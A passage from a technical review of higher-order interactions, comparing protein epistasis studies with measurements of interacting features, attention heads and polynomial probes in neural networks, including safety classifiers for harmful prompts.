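Higher orders also mattered more for variants unlike the training data. For the virus shell protein, Sethi and Zou trained on a random 20% of the variants and grouped the rest by the average number of sites at which they differed from the training variants. The R² of single effects fell from about 0.8 for near variants to 0.4 for distant ones. For variants that differed at more than ten sites on average, orders three to eight provided almost all of the benefit from interactions and explained an extra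 10% to 12% of the total variance. A random test set contains few such variants, so its overall R² hardly reflects them.

The extra accuracy may not come from higher-order interactions in the protein. When Sethi and Zou trained on less data, the higher-order share of the interaction variance sometimes rose above 80%. Since the protein was the same, the share must depend partly on what each network can learn from a limited sample. For example, a deeper network may pick up pair interactions that the one-layer network missed. The simulation does not rule this out, because it used most of a small table.

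Reviewers at the journal eLife raised other doubts about the paper. One asked for a comparison with existing tools such as MoCHI, which can fit pairwise and higher-order terms together with a curve. Another thought the paper overstated how interpretable the network is, wanted a stronger justification for the sigmoid, and found the grouping of interaction orders unclear. The sigmoid matters most here, because a curve of the wrong shape leaves errors that extra interactions can absorb. The grouping matters too, because the second layer adds orders three and four together, so its benefit cannot be assigned to triples alone.

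Having many possible combinations doesn't always mean having strong higher-order interactions. In *The genetic architecture of protein stability*, Faure, Martí-Aranda and colleagues (2024) sampled from sets of more than 10 billion possible variants and found that the rules governing stability were very simple in at least some proteins.

### What carries over to networks

The median R² of 0.96 is a poor starting guess for a network. Park and colleagues suggest that pairs may explain so much in their data because each experiment held most of the protein constant. How two amino acids interact depends on the protein's folded shape. If other mutations change that shape, they also change the pair interactions, which produces higher-order epistasis. Varying a few sites probably either leaves the fold intact or destroys it, so these experiments would rarely reveal this kind of higher-order epistasis.

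In a network test, the prompt is the closest equivalent to the rest of the protein. Ma and colleagues vary 16 features at one position of one prompt and hold the text constant, much as a protein experiment holds the other sites constant. A good pairwise fit in that setting is comparable to the protein results. When the network is in use, however, prompts vary freely, and a new prompt can change which features are active and which tokens the attention heads attend to.

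An interaction between two components that is positive on half of the prompts and equally negative on the rest averages to zero. A separate pairwise model for each prompt can fit perfectly, while a single pairwise model for all the prompts misses the interaction. A single model needs a third-order term to describe both kinds of prompt, with the kind of prompt as the third component. Good pairwise fits on individual prompts are therefore weak evidence that one pairwise model will work for the whole network.

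The physical reasons for expecting simplicity in proteins don't apply to neural networks either. Biochemists expect binding energies to be roughly additive, and an amino acid touches only a few neighbours. An attention head, however, can combine information from distant parts of a text, and training can produce a feature that needs many conditions at once. Interactions in networks may still turn out to be mostly pairwise, but the evidence for that has to come from studying networks.

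The methods used in the protein experiments apply to neural networks better than the numerical results do. Researchers testing a network can report the gain from including higher-order interactions as a share of both the total variance and the interaction variance, since a gain that looks negligible by the first measure may not by the second. Anyone using a fitted model of the interactions to decide whether to remove one more feature should also check how often it correctly predicts whether a single removal will raise or lower the output.

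Network researchers can also test whether pair interactions stay the same when the context changes, which takes a lot of work with proteins. One of the 20 datasets, on an influenza surface protein, came from an experiment that put the same set of mutations into six versions of the protein. Park and colleagues analysed only the version with the most precise measurements, so their result doesn't show whether the interactions stay the same when the rest of the protein changes. In a network, researchers can change the context by changing the prompt. They can fit the pair interactions on one prompt, keep them fixed, and measure how well they predict the responses on other prompts where the same features are active.

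## What has been measured among features inside networks

No collection of network measurements matches the 20 protein datasets. The closest comes from Ma and colleagues, who applied one analysis to SAE features in 18 combinations of model and behaviour. Single effects explained most of the variation at the later layers, which were the study's main focus. Single effects explained less at earlier layers, and much less when the researchers added new directions to steer the model. There is far less evidence about interactions among three or more features, and some of it is easy to misread.

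### Sixteen features at one late layer

The three main models are Gemma-3 4B, Mistral-7B and Llama-3.1 8B, each tested at a layer about two thirds to three quarters of the way through. The six behaviours are copying a repeated name, making a verb agree with its subject, choosing a pronoun, recalling a fact, identifying an indirect object and comparing two numbers. Each setting has 1,000 prompts. For each prompt, the researchers recorded the response to 384 combinations of the 16 most active features.

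For the best model with terms up to order r, they define a residual:

Rᵣ = (average squared error of the model) / (variance of the response)

When each feature is on half the time, R₁ is the variance share of all interactions and R₂ is the share of interactions among three or more features. The pairwise share is the part of what single effects miss that pairs recover:

pairwise share = (R₁ − R₂) / R₁

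The table gives medians over prompts for six of the 18 settings. The last two columns are this report's own calculations, not the paper's. The first multiplies what single effects miss by the fraction of it that pairs do not recover. This is approximate because both numbers are medians. The second divides the result by 2.2, the factor by which fitting 137 coefficients to 256 combinations should inflate the error.

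| Setting | Missed by single effects | Pairwise share | Missed with pairs included | Corrected for fitting error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, subject-verb agreement | 2.4% | 87% | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Mistral-7B, indirect object | 1.5% | 76% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Gemma-3 4B, greater-than | 2.1% | 28% | 1.5% | 0.7% |
| Gemma-3 4B, factual recall | 5.3% | 73% | 1.4% | 0.6% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, factual recall | 7.7% | 69% | 2.4% | 1.1% |
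| Llama-3.1 8B, pronoun preference | 8.2% | 78% | 1.8% | 0.8% |

Across all 18 settings, single effects leave between 1.5% and 8.2% of the variation unexplained (R₁), and pairwise interactions explain between 28% and 87% of that remainder. These shares are probably too low, because fitting error inflates R₂, the variation still unexplained after adding pairs, by a factor of about 2.2 but R₁ by only 1.07. A response with no pairwise interactions would therefore have an estimated pairwise share of about −100%. Correcting for this inflation raises the share from 28% to about 64% for Gemma's greater-than task and from 87% to about 94% for Mistral's agreement task.

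Interactions beyond pairs therefore seem to account for about 1% of the variation or less in these settings. These estimates are based on medians, however, and prompts differ. On one pronoun prompt that Ma and colleagues show as an example, single effects leave 17% of the variation unexplained and the pairwise model still leaves 4%.

### What pairs add to predictions

Ma and colleagues also measured rank fidelity, the rank correlation between predicted and actual responses on held-out combinations. It averaged 0.978 with single effects alone and 0.996 with pairs added. The gain is easier to see when the model is used to choose a combination. With single effects, the combination with the highest predicted response fell short of the actual best by 2.7% of the range of responses. Adding pairs reduced the shortfall to 0.5%.

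A small residual provably guarantees that a model orders the combinations well. For two random combinations, a mistake in their order is weighted by the squared difference between their responses. A model that reverses the two must make an error on the difference at least as large as the difference itself, so the weighted share of mistakes can't exceed the model's residual. The measured share was far smaller than the residual. For factual recall in Llama, it was 0.0026 with single effects, about a thirtieth of the residual, and 0.0006 with pairs.

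It was harder to predict whether a combination raises or lowers the response relative to the unmodified activation. The pairwise models predicted the wrong direction for 2% to 11% of held-out combinations. In Gemma's greater-than task, adding pairwise terms reduced these errors only from 12.9% to 10.7%. The errors arise partly because the comparison uses the fitted model's prediction for the state with all 16 features on, which a random sample almost never includes. A tester can measure that state and use the measured value instead.

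SAEs that reconstruct activations more accurately do not necessarily have features that combine more simply. Ma and colleagues compared six SAEs at the same site in Gemma-3 1B. Reconstruction error barely correlated with the rate of wrong directions (−0.11 to −0.01), while the first-order residual correlated with it more strongly (0.27 to 0.43). Someone choosing an SAE for combined interventions should therefore measure additivity separately.

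### Earlier layers leave more to explain

Testing the same behaviours at earlier layers gave much larger residuals.

| Setting | Layers | Missed by single effects | Pairwise share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B, indirect object | 8 → 24 | 12.7% → 1.5% | 34% → 76% |
| Gemma-3 4B, indirect object | 9 → 29 | 22.6% → 7.3% | 56% → 84% |
| Llama-3.1 8B, factual recall | 8 → 27 | 28.2% → 9.2% | 48% → 79% |
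| Llama-3.1 8B, simple copying | 8 → 27 | 20.0% → 25.6% | 54% → 78% |
| GPT-2 small, simple copying | 4 → 10 | 29.8% → 1.3% | 34% → 95% |
| Pythia-70M, simple copying | 1 → 5 | 13.7% → 0.07% | 59% → 99.8% |

Single effects left between 11% and 32% of the variation unexplained at the earliest layers tested. Pairwise models still left roughly 5% to 20% unexplained, or about 2% to 9% after correcting for fitting error. Reporting only late layers could therefore underestimate higher-order interactions severalfold.

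This trend is probably due in part to the number of layers still to run. Random rotations of the features showed the same fall in the first-order residual in eight of nine comparisons, so the fall is not specific to SAE features. The Pythia result is an extreme case because layer 5 is the last of the model's six layers, and little computation remains beyond the final normalization and readout. Normalization still makes the contributions interact, but when the changes are small, most of that interaction is pairwise.

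The trend across layers is not smooth, so one layer is not enough to characterize a model. In Llama, the first-order residual for simple copying fell to 4.5% at layer 21 and then rose to 25.6% at layer 27. The greater-than task showed a similar rise, from 5.6% to 21.5%. The reason for these rises is unclear. In Gemma, the residual left by pairwise models on the greater-than task rose from 7.6% at layer 9 to 9.0% at layer 17, then fell to 1.5% and 0.9% at the two later layers.

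### Adding directions instead of removing features

In their multiple-choice experiment, Ma and colleagues instead steered Llama-3.1 8B by adding directions that need not be active on the prompt. The 16 directions come from SAE features between layers 12 and 30 whose activity correlates with correct answers on MMLU-Pro, a set of difficult questions. They added each combination of directions at fixed, published strengths and measured the model's accuracy on 1,400 questions.

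| | Single effects | With pairs |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out residual | 0.642 | 0.389 |
| Rank fidelity | 0.587 | 0.779 |
| Weighted ordering error | 0.144 | 0.061 |

The held-out residual is 39% of the variation, but it includes fitting error as well as higher-order interactions. With 137 coefficients fitted to 512 combinations, that error should inflate the residual by a factor of about 1.37. Dividing by that factor leaves about 28% for higher-order interactions. By the same approximation, single effects account for about 38% and pairs for about 34%.

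Even the 28% may be partly specific to these questions, because accuracy counts each answer as right or wrong. Each answer that flips makes accuracy jump, and that jump depends on many directions at once. Averaging over more questions smooths these jumps out. This fits the results for the 14 subjects, each with only 100 questions, where the pairwise residual averaged 0.56. Adding pairs helped some subjects much more than others, raising rank fidelity from 0.32 to 0.71 in chemistry but leaving it at 0.87 in engineering.

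The share of variation that single effects leave unexplained also depends on the number of directions. In a smaller run, it was 0.26 with six directions, 0.50 with eight and 0.78 with 16. The main run gave 0.64 with 16. Fitting error alone should not produce a difference that large, so these estimates can change considerably from one sample to another.

### Redundancy does not rule out higher orders

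Kendiukhov (2026), in *Exhaustive Circuit Mapping of a Single-Cell Foundation Model Reveals Massive Redundancy*, tested eight triplets of SAE features in Geneformer, a transformer trained on gene activity in about 100 million cells, with genes as its tokens. Each triplet contained features from layers 0, 5 and 11, mostly with labels from the same biological pathway. Kendiukhov removed every combination of the three features in 200 cells and measured the effect on features at layer 17.

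The redundancy ratio divides the effect of removing a set of features together by the sum of the effects of removing each one alone. A ratio of 1 means the effects add. The average was 0.74 for pairs and 0.59 for triplets from the same pathway. Among 5,000 affected targets, the joint effect exceeded the sum in only seven, or 0.14%. Kendiukhov calls this excess "synergy" and concludes from its rarity that the model has no higher-order gates that need several features at once.

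That conclusion does not follow. The third-order term is the loss from removing all three features, minus the losses from removing each pair, plus the losses from removing each feature alone. The table applies this formula to some simple cases.

| How the features combine | Remove one | Remove two | Remove three | Triplet ratio | Third-order term |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Effects add | 1 | 2 | 3 | 1 | 0 |
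| All three are needed | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.33 | 1 |
| Any one is enough | 0 | 0 | 1 | infinite | 1 |
| Pairs interact, but not triples | 1 | 1.48 | 1.44 | 0.48 | 0 |
| Geneformer averages | 1 | 1.48 | 1.77 | 0.59 | 0.33 |

When all three features are needed, removing a second or third one adds no further loss. The features therefore count as completely redundant by the ratio, yet the third-order term is 1 − 3 + 3 = 1. Kendiukhov rules out this kind of gate. When any one feature is enough, the features are duplicates, but the joint loss exceeds the sum of the individual losses and so counts as synergy.

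The last row is calculated from the average ratios, assuming that the three features have equal single effects. Under that assumption, pair interactions alone would give a triplet ratio of 0.48, so the reported 0.59 implies a third-order term about a third as large as a single effect. Kendiukhov defines this term in the methods but does not report its values.

The scale can also make additive effects look less than additive. Kendiukhov reports each effect as Cohen's d, a mean change divided by a standard deviation. A companion study, *Causal Circuit Tracing Reveals Distinct Computational Architectures in Single-Cell Foundation Models* (2026), calculates the change in each cell before accumulating the statistics. If the standard deviation is that of these changes, and two features have equal, additive effects that vary independently between cells, removing both doubles the mean change but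 multiplies the standard deviation by only √2. The ratio of the joint effect to the sum of the separate effects is then 1/√2, or 0.71. For three features, it is 1/√3, or 0.58.

Those values are very close to the reported 0.74 and 0.59, so the apparent redundancy could come largely from the scale, even if the raw effects are additive. Repeating the calculation with raw mean changes would show whether it does.

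### Dependence, backups and synergy

Researchers understand some attention heads in language models well enough to check what causes subadditive losses. Vaidyanathan, Arbour and colleagues (2026), in *The Curse of Multiple Mediators*, studied the GPT-2 small circuit that identifies an indirect object. They replaced heads' outputs with those from an altered prompt. In all 36 pairs of a head that helps detect the repeated name and a later head that uses this information, replacing both outputs caused a smaller loss than the sum of the losses from replacing each alone. The later head depends on the earlier one, so disabling either disrupts the same computation, even though the heads are not duplicates.

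Some backup heads show the opposite pattern. Disabling one of them lowered the logit difference by 0.05 when the main name-copying heads were working and by 0.31 when they were not. For three other heads that researchers had labelled as backups, the effect of disabling them was almost the same in both conditions, so the interaction has to be measured rather than inferred from a label based on a head's function.

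The effects of removing a few heads can look additive because the test leaves their backups in place. In *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026), removing three main name-copying heads separately lowered the same model's score margin by a total of 0.30, and removing them together lowered it by 0.28. These effects were almost additive, and both drops were small compared with the full margin of 2.57. When the backup heads were also removed, the effects were strongly non-additive.

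The word "synergy" can refer to opposite results, depending on whether a study removes features or restores them. If two features are both needed, removing both causes a smaller loss than the sum of the losses from removing each alone. Starting with both off, restoring both produces a larger gain than the sum of the gains from restoring each alone. The two tests use the same four measurements: both features on, each one on alone, and both off. Comparing studies therefore requires checking which test each one used.

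Chen, He and Mesgarani (2026), in *Prune, Interpret, Evaluate (PIE)*, measured synergy by restoring features. They used cross-layer transcoders, which replace a model's feedforward layers with sparse features that can each write to several later layers. In Llama-3.2 1B, a feature for words starting with J had a synergy of +0.156 with a feature for given names. Its synergy with a feature specific to "Jacob" was −0.375, which suggests overlap.

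The study used such scores to decide which features to keep, with a bonus for features that reinforced those already selected. With 50 features per prompt on the indirect-object task, the bonus reduced the KL divergence from the original model's predictions from 1.33 to 1.22 in Llama and from 0.91 to 0.82 in Gemma-2 2B. With 200 features it made no difference, so pair interactions helped most when few features were kept. The study did not measure interactions among three features.

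Adding selected pair terms does not always correct a single-effects model. *Perturbation Probing* (2026) removed pairs of important neurons in Llama-3.2 3B and Qwen3-4B. Across prompts, the summed pair interactions had correlations of only 0.20 and 0.18 with the error left by adding single-neuron effects. The paper presents this as support for the additive ranking. But with 16 prompts, a correlation of 0.20 has a 95% confidence interval from about −0.33 to 0.63, so the test could easily have missed a useful pairwise correction.

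### A task that needs three inputs at once

*Causal and Interpretable Structures in LLM Compositional Tasks* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) gives the clearest example of a language model using a three-way term. Its prompts ask the model to apply the interval between two months to a third. If the first two months are January and March and the third is May, the answer is July. If the months' numbers are A, B and C, the answer is month C + B − A, wrapping around after December.

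A pairwise model cannot describe this answer at all. For example, the response could be 1 when the answer is July and 0 otherwise, with all 1,728 combinations of three months weighted equally. For any two fixed months, exactly one of the 12 choices for the third gives July, so the average response is always 1/12. All the single effects and pair interactions are therefore zero, and the three-way interaction accounts for all of the variation.

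Arora and colleagues averaged over prompts to split the activation at the last token into a mean, three single-month terms, three pair terms and one three-way term. These terms add up exactly to the original activation. They then removed one term at one layer, ran the rest of the network, and checked whether the correct month was among the three highest-scoring tokens. With no term removed, Llama-3.1 8B ranked the correct month in the top three on 85% of prompts.

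Between layers 15 and 17, removing the pair term for the first two months sharply reduced accuracy. From about layer 18, removing the three-way term had this effect instead. Keeping only the mean and the three-way term at these later layers gave higher accuracy than the unmodified model, so the other terms seem to interfere. Removing the first pair term at layer 15 also prevented the three-way term from forming later. The network appears to compute the interval first and then combine it with the third month. Arora and colleagues found a similar progression in six other models, with 3 to 24 billion parameters.

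The other two pair terms also had a clear geometric structure, but removing them hardly affected accuracy. An interaction's size or regularity in the activations is therefore not enough to show that the network uses it.

This result is compatible with nearly additive SAE features. The calculation is third-order in the three months but second-order in the interval and the third month. A later feature that represents "the answer is July" could affect the output on its own. Late features may therefore combine nearly additively because earlier layers have already computed the higher-order interactions.

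Few other studies have measured three-way interactions in language models. In Erramilli's three groups of GPT-2 heads, discussed earlier, the three-way interaction was much smaller than the largest pairwise interaction. Bouchaffra (2026), in *A Game-Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher-Order Synergy in Attention Heads*, computed three-way terms for heads in TinyLlama and in the first layer of BERT and GPT-2. All were negative, but they describe statistical overlap between attention patterns, not effects on behaviour.

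The results also seem to depend on the sample size. Nearly all the pair values for BERT are about 6.215, which is the logarithm of 500, the number of texts. If every text gives each head a different pattern, any two heads will have exactly this value, however unrelated they are. The results are therefore poor evidence about how heads interact.

### Where measurements are missing

The residuals in Ma and colleagues' test of 16 features show roughly how much pairs leave unexplained. Nobody has yet fitted all 560 triples among those features, so it is not known how much of the remainder comes from triples and how much from larger groups. The main tests also cover only the most active features at one token position, so they do not measure how features at different positions interact or what happens when a normally inactive feature becomes active.

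The largest model in these studies has 24 billion parameters, and the largest with SAE measurements has 8 billion. Most of the language tasks have short prompts and a response that depends on the next token. None of the studies measures interaction orders for refusing a harmful request, deceiving a user or carrying out a long task with tools. In those cases, an early change can alter the text the model reads later, which creates interactions that a single-token test cannot detect.

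Some of these gaps would take little compute to fill. A complete table for ten features takes 1,024 runs per prompt, so researchers could measure every order of interaction behind the first token of a refusal in the same 4- to 8-billion-parameter models. Long tasks would take much more compute, because each combination of features requires running the whole task, and repeating it if the model samples its output.

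## What is gained by giving a model or a probe higher orders

The tests so far measure how much of a finished network's response a pairwise description captures. Another way to test truncation is to train a model, decoder or classifier that cannot represent interactions above a chosen order, then raise the limit and see what improves. The result depends on more than the interactions in the data, because a model may fail to learn a high-order interaction that it can represent.

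### What training finds first

A response is sensitive to a component if switching that component changes the response. Take a response that is +1 for half of the combinations and −1 for the other half. By the earlier formula for the average squared effect of one switch, the average number of components to which it is sensitive is

average sensitivity = V₁ + 2V₂ + 3V₃ + …

where Vₖ is again the variance that belongs to order k. A response that copies one component has a sensitivity of 1. The parity of n components, which is the product of all n signs, has a sensitivity of n, because switching any one of them reverses it.

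Hahn and Rofin (2024) prove in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?* that transformers whose output is sensitive to many parts of the input occupy isolated points in the space of possible weights. Small changes to the weights destroy this sensitivity, so training tends to learn less sensitive functions.

This works against very high orders but hardly distinguishes pairs from triples. If the average sensitivity is 3, at most 30% of the variance can belong to orders of ten and above, because average sensitivity is the sum of each order's share of the variance multiplied by that order. But a product of three components also has a sensitivity of 3, however long the input is. A model that writes out its working can avoid the problem even for parity, since each step only combines the running result with one new component.

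*The merged-staircase property* (Abbe, Boix-Adsera and Misiakiewicz, 2022) studies which functions a two-layer network can learn from a number of examples roughly proportional to the number of components. Such a function's terms have to form a staircase, in which each new term adds at most one component that the earlier terms lack. For example, x₁ + x₁x₂ + x₁x₂x₃ is a staircase, but x₁x₂x₃ alone and x₁ + x₁x₂x₃ are not, because in both of them the term x₁x₂x₃ adds more than one new component.

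Early in training, only x₁ correlates with the response by itself, so the network learns it first. Once a hidden unit depends on x₁, making that unit depend on x₂ as well reduces the error further, and the same then happens with x₃. In an isolated triple, no variable correlates with the response by itself, so the network has no variable to learn first. The decision trees in ProxySPEX miss such triples for the same reason. Networks can still learn them, but they need much more data.

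Transformers seem to follow a similar sequence. *ORBIT-FMIB* (Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and colleagues, 2026) cites work by Rende and colleagues in which transformers learned lower-order dependencies before higher-order ones.

### Small networks trained on single and double mutants

In *Beyond Tokens*, Rahimimovassagh, Garibay and Yousefi (2026) measured how well small networks learn each order of interaction in GB1, the protein dataset with four strongly interacting sites. They trained the networks on 424 variants with at most two mutations and tested them on variants with three or four.

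Their method, ORBIT, considers the natural amino acid and one alternative at each of four sites, which gives 16 variants. It calculates the Walsh coefficients of these variants twice, once from the measured fitness and once from the network's predictions. The score for each order is the R² between the two sets of coefficients over 613 such groups of variants. A score below zero means the network does worse than always guessing the average coefficient. The network scores in the table are averages over 20 training runs.

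| Model | First order | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear model | 0.41 | 0.00 | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| Plain network, 2 hidden layers | 0.54 | 0.50 | 0.12 | −0.04 |
| Plain network, 3 hidden layers | 0.70 | 0.62 | 0.30 | −0.03 |
| Plain network, 4 hidden layers | 0.71 | 0.65 | 0.34 | 0.00 |
| Sites encoded separately, 2 hidden layers | 0.55 | 0.49 | 0.21 | 0.02 |
| Pairs of sites mixed at the input, 2 hidden layers | 0.55 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.05 |

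The networks recovered the first two orders much better than the third, and they recovered almost none of the fourth. Adding hidden layers nearly tripled the plain network's third-order score, but the three other designs showed no significant third-order gain from depth. The deeper networks also had more weights, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of depth from the effect of size.

The last two rows compare networks that differ in whether they receive pair information at the start. Mixing the sites made the pair interactions easier to read from the first layer, but it did not clearly improve the predictions at any order. The hidden layers can probably build the pairs without the mixing.

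Surprisingly, the networks recovered some third-order interactions even though the training data contain no triple mutants. Measuring a third-order term relative to the natural protein requires a triple mutant. The third-order Walsh coefficients depend only on terms of order three and four, so the data provide no direct information about them either.

The networks must therefore be extrapolating, and they could be using a global nonlinearity to do so. Suppose each mutation halves the fitness, from 1 to 0.5 to 0.25. A pairwise model built from these values predicts 0.25 for the triple mutant. A network that has learned the halving pattern predicts the correct value, 0.125, and so gets the third-order term of −0.125 right without training on any triple mutants. The third-order scores may measure this kind of extrapolation more than anything the networks learned about specific triples.

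### Orders the explanation drops and orders the network never learned

An explanation can leave out interactions that the network uses, or the network may never have learned some of the interactions in the task. To tell these two failures apart, the tester must compare the network with the task as well as with the explanation.

Suppose the correct response is 1 when three components are all on and 0 otherwise. One network has learned this rule, and another has learned only its best pairwise approximation.

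| Components on | Correct response | Network with the triple | Network with pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | −0.125 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0.875 |
| R² of a pairwise explanation of the network | | 0.86 | 1.00 |
| R² of the network on the task | | 1.00 | 0.86 |

The pairwise explanation fits the worse network perfectly. A high R² therefore doesn't show whether the network has learned the interactions its task needs. The explanation may also fit a later version of the network less well, because further training may add the missing three-way interaction.

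ORBIT compares networks with measured fitness, while Ma and colleagues compare explanations with a network, so their results measure different things even when both are an R² for each order.

Comparing orders inside a network is even harder. The ORBIT-FMIB study tested whether ESM-2, a language model trained on protein sequences, loses higher-order information about GB1 in its later layers. For each order, the study estimated how strongly each layer's activations depend on the measured interactions, then divided the last layer's value by the highest value at any layer.

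In the first run, this ratio averaged 0.97 for orders one and two and 0.86 for orders three and four, which suggested that protein models selectively lose higher orders. When they repeated the whole analysis with the same code, data and random seeds, the gap shrank from 0.107 to 0.017, and it changed sign under another reasonable way of scoring the same results. They concluded that the question is still open.

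### Layers that multiply

Some networks have a known limit on the order of each layer. Many language models use gated layers, which compute two weighted sums of the input, pass one through a curve, and multiply the results. A *bilinear layer* leaves out the curve. Each of its outputs is

output = sum over i and j of Bᵢⱼxᵢxⱼ

where the numbers Bᵢⱼ come directly from the layer's weights. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2025), in *Bilinear MLPs Enable Weight-Based Mechanistic Interpretability*, show that such layers perform competitively and that one can study their interactions without running them on any data.

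The formula is exactly second order for the on/off tests in this field too. Suppose there are 16 features, and the input is a fixed remainder plus the contribution δᵢ of each feature i that is on. Multiplying out the formula gives a constant, single effects and pairwise terms, but no higher-order terms. If B is symmetric, the interaction between features i and j is 2δᵢᵀBδⱼ. A pairwise model with 137 coefficients would reproduce the formula's value for all 65,536 on/off combinations.

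To make B easier to interpret, Pearce and colleagues rewrite it as a weighted sum of squares. A simple product, for example, is

x₁x₂ = ¼(x₁ + x₂)² − ¼(x₁ − x₂)²

In image classifiers and small language models, they found that a few such squares often capture much of what an output does. In one language model, they used the weights to trace a circuit for negated sentiment, as in "not good".

As in the epistatic transformer, each stacked layer doubles the highest possible interaction order, so L layers allow orders up to 2ᴸ. With four layers, the limit is 16, which excludes no interaction in a test of 16 features. Normalization and ordinary attention between the layers also invalidate the exact formula.

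Even if pairwise interactions fully explain each layer, the whole network can therefore still have strong higher-order interactions. For example, Llama's calculation with months produces a three-way interaction through two pairwise steps.

### Interaction terms in a sparse autoencoder

The decoder of an ordinary SAE only adds up feature contributions. Koromilas, Demou and colleagues (2026), in *PolySAE*, let it multiply features as well:

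h ≈ constant + sum of zᵢdᵢ + λ₂ × (sum of zᵢzⱼbᵢⱼ) + λ₃ × (sum of zᵢzⱼzₖtᵢⱼₖ)

With higher orders, each pair of active features contributes its own direction b, and each triple its own direction t. The paper's example is "Starbucks", which an ordinary SAE must represent with either a dedicated feature or a sum of "star" and "coffee" that could equally describe the two words appearing together.

Storing a separate direction for every pair of features would be impractical, so the decoder compresses all the features into a short list of numbers (64 for GPT-2 small), squares and cubes each number, and assigns a direction to each result. Squaring a sum produces products of pairs of features, and cubing it produces products of triples. For GPT-2 small, this adds only about 3% to the number of weights.

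Koromilas and colleagues compared the two kinds of SAE on four language models, with three versions of each. Reconstruction error was higher with the interaction terms in seven of the 12 comparisons, equal in two and lower in three. The interaction terms can always be set to zero, so the higher errors must come from how training went.

PolySAE outperformed the ordinary SAE when classifiers used one feature at a time to sort texts by topic, language or sentiment. Average F1, a score that penalizes both missed cases and false alarms, rose by about 8%. In the standard version for GPT-2, it rose from 67.1 to 77.9. But much of this advantage disappears when the classifier can use five features. Adding the published gains from the extra features gives 82.3 for the ordinary SAE and 84.7 for PolySAE. For the same version on Gemma-2 2B, the ordinary SAE scores higher, at 84.6 compared with 77.6 for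 PolySAE.

These classifiers read only the feature values z, so they never use the interaction terms. Training with those terms seems to have changed what the individual features represent, which could be useful but is a different benefit from describing interactions. The main comparisons are also between decoders with both the quadratic and cubic terms and decoders with neither, so they do not show how much pairs contributed or whether triples added anything.

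The steering test has a similar limitation, because it leaves out the learned pair direction bᵢⱼ. To make GPT-2 mention a combined concept, the researchers added only the two features' single directions, dᵢ + dⱼ, to its activations. With the directions for "Canada" and "oil", the model named the Keystone XL pipeline. PolySAE's directions worked better than the ordinary SAE's for 21 of 27 concepts.

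The pair terms themselves provide more direct evidence. A language model scored 70,000 of the stronger pairs on how well each matched the concept that its two features suggest together, and 12% scored above 0.9. The strength of a pair term also barely correlates (0.06) with how often its two features appear together. This low correlation is limited evidence, because a pair with a large weight doesn't affect any reconstruction if its two features are never active at once.

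### Safety classifiers that add one degree at a time

A *probe* is a small classifier that reads a network's activations, for example to detect a harmful request before the model answers it. The usual choice is a linear probe, which adds up the activation's numbers with fixed weights. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, extend it with higher-degree terms:

score = w₀ + w·z + sum of λᵣ(uᵣ·z)² + sum of μᵣ(vᵣ·z)³ + …

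Here z is the average activation over all tokens of the prompt, so a linear probe can only add up a separate contribution from each token. A product of two such averages contains a product for every pair of token positions, so the squared terms can respond to one property early in the prompt combined with another later on.

Writing the terms as powers of weighted sums keeps the number of weights manageable. For an activation of 3,072 numbers, a full quadratic probe needs about 4.7 million weights for its degree-two part. Using 64 squares of weighted sums instead takes about 197,000.

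Oldfield and colleagues train the probe, which they call a truncated polynomial classifier, one degree at a time. They fit the linear part, freeze it, fit the squares to reduce the remaining classification error, freeze those, and continue with the cubes. Stopping after any degree therefore leaves a working classifier, and adding a degree doesn't change the scores from the lower ones.

They tested it on WildGuardMix, a collection of about 88,500 harmful and harmless prompts, using four language models with up to 30 billion parameters. At best, for particular models and categories of harmful prompt, accuracy was 10% higher than with a linear probe and 6% higher than with a small neural network of the same size.

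The probe can also stop early. After each degree, it converts the score to a probability and evaluates the next degree only if that probability lies between τ and 1 − τ, for a threshold τ chosen in advance. With this rule, the probe performed on par with the full polynomial while using, on average, only slightly more weights per prompt than a linear probe.

The rule can fail when a risk depends on an interaction, because if the linear part is confidently wrong about a prompt, the classifier stops before evaluating the term that would have corrected it. A tester should therefore run the classifier at every degree on a sample of the prompts that stopped early.

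### What degrees two and three add

*Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (Lee and Kondor, 2026) gives a reason to prefer polynomials to other extensions of linear probes. Two networks can produce identical outputs while storing their final activations in different coordinates, related by a rotation, stretch or shift. A family of probes that forms a finite-dimensional linear space contains the same functions in all such coordinates only if it consists of all polynomials up to some degree, or of zero alone.

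This is consistent with Ma and colleagues' test, in which rotating the features changed the first-order residual. A polynomial probe covers every possible activation, while an on/off test covers only the combinations of the chosen components, and rotated components produce different combinations. Degree also isn't quite the same as interaction order, since the square of a single feature has degree two but involves no other feature.

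Lee and Kondor tested the gain from each degree on the task of predicting whether a subject and a verb agree in number, using three small Pythia language models. They trained 30 linear probes for grammatical properties and applied them to both words, which gave 60 scores. Classifiers of different degrees then combined these scores to predict agreement. The results are AUROC values, the probability that a random agreeing pair scores higher than a random disagreeing one, so 0.5 is chance.

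| Model | Linear | Linear plus one product | All degree-two terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M | 0.733 | 0.901 | 0.819 |
| Pythia-160M | 0.740 | 0.930 | 0.855 |
| Pythia-410M | 0.755 | 0.955 | 0.872 |

The single product, which multiplies one weighted sum of the scores by another, gains 16.8 to 20.0 points over the linear classifier. A classifier with every degree-two term can represent any such product, but it gains less because it overfits. It has 1,830 degree-two terms and fits its 4,000 training pairs almost perfectly.

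The results depend on the choice of components as well as the degree. When the classifiers used the raw activations of Pythia-410M instead of the 60 scores, the linear one reached 0.636 and one with products reached only 0.723. Testing only the raw activations would therefore have made pairs seem much less helpful. For some properties, pairs don't help at all. For example, a linear probe detects whether a single word is singular or plural as well as a quadratic one does.

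Degree-three terms added at most 0.1 points on labels that require three properties at once, such as a singular noun that is the subject of its sentence. This is weak evidence that three-way interactions are unimportant, because a classifier only has to put the right cases above a threshold. If each property scores 0 or 1, a linear probe can detect the label by adding the three scores and checking whether the total exceeds 2.5, even though the label has a third-order interaction.

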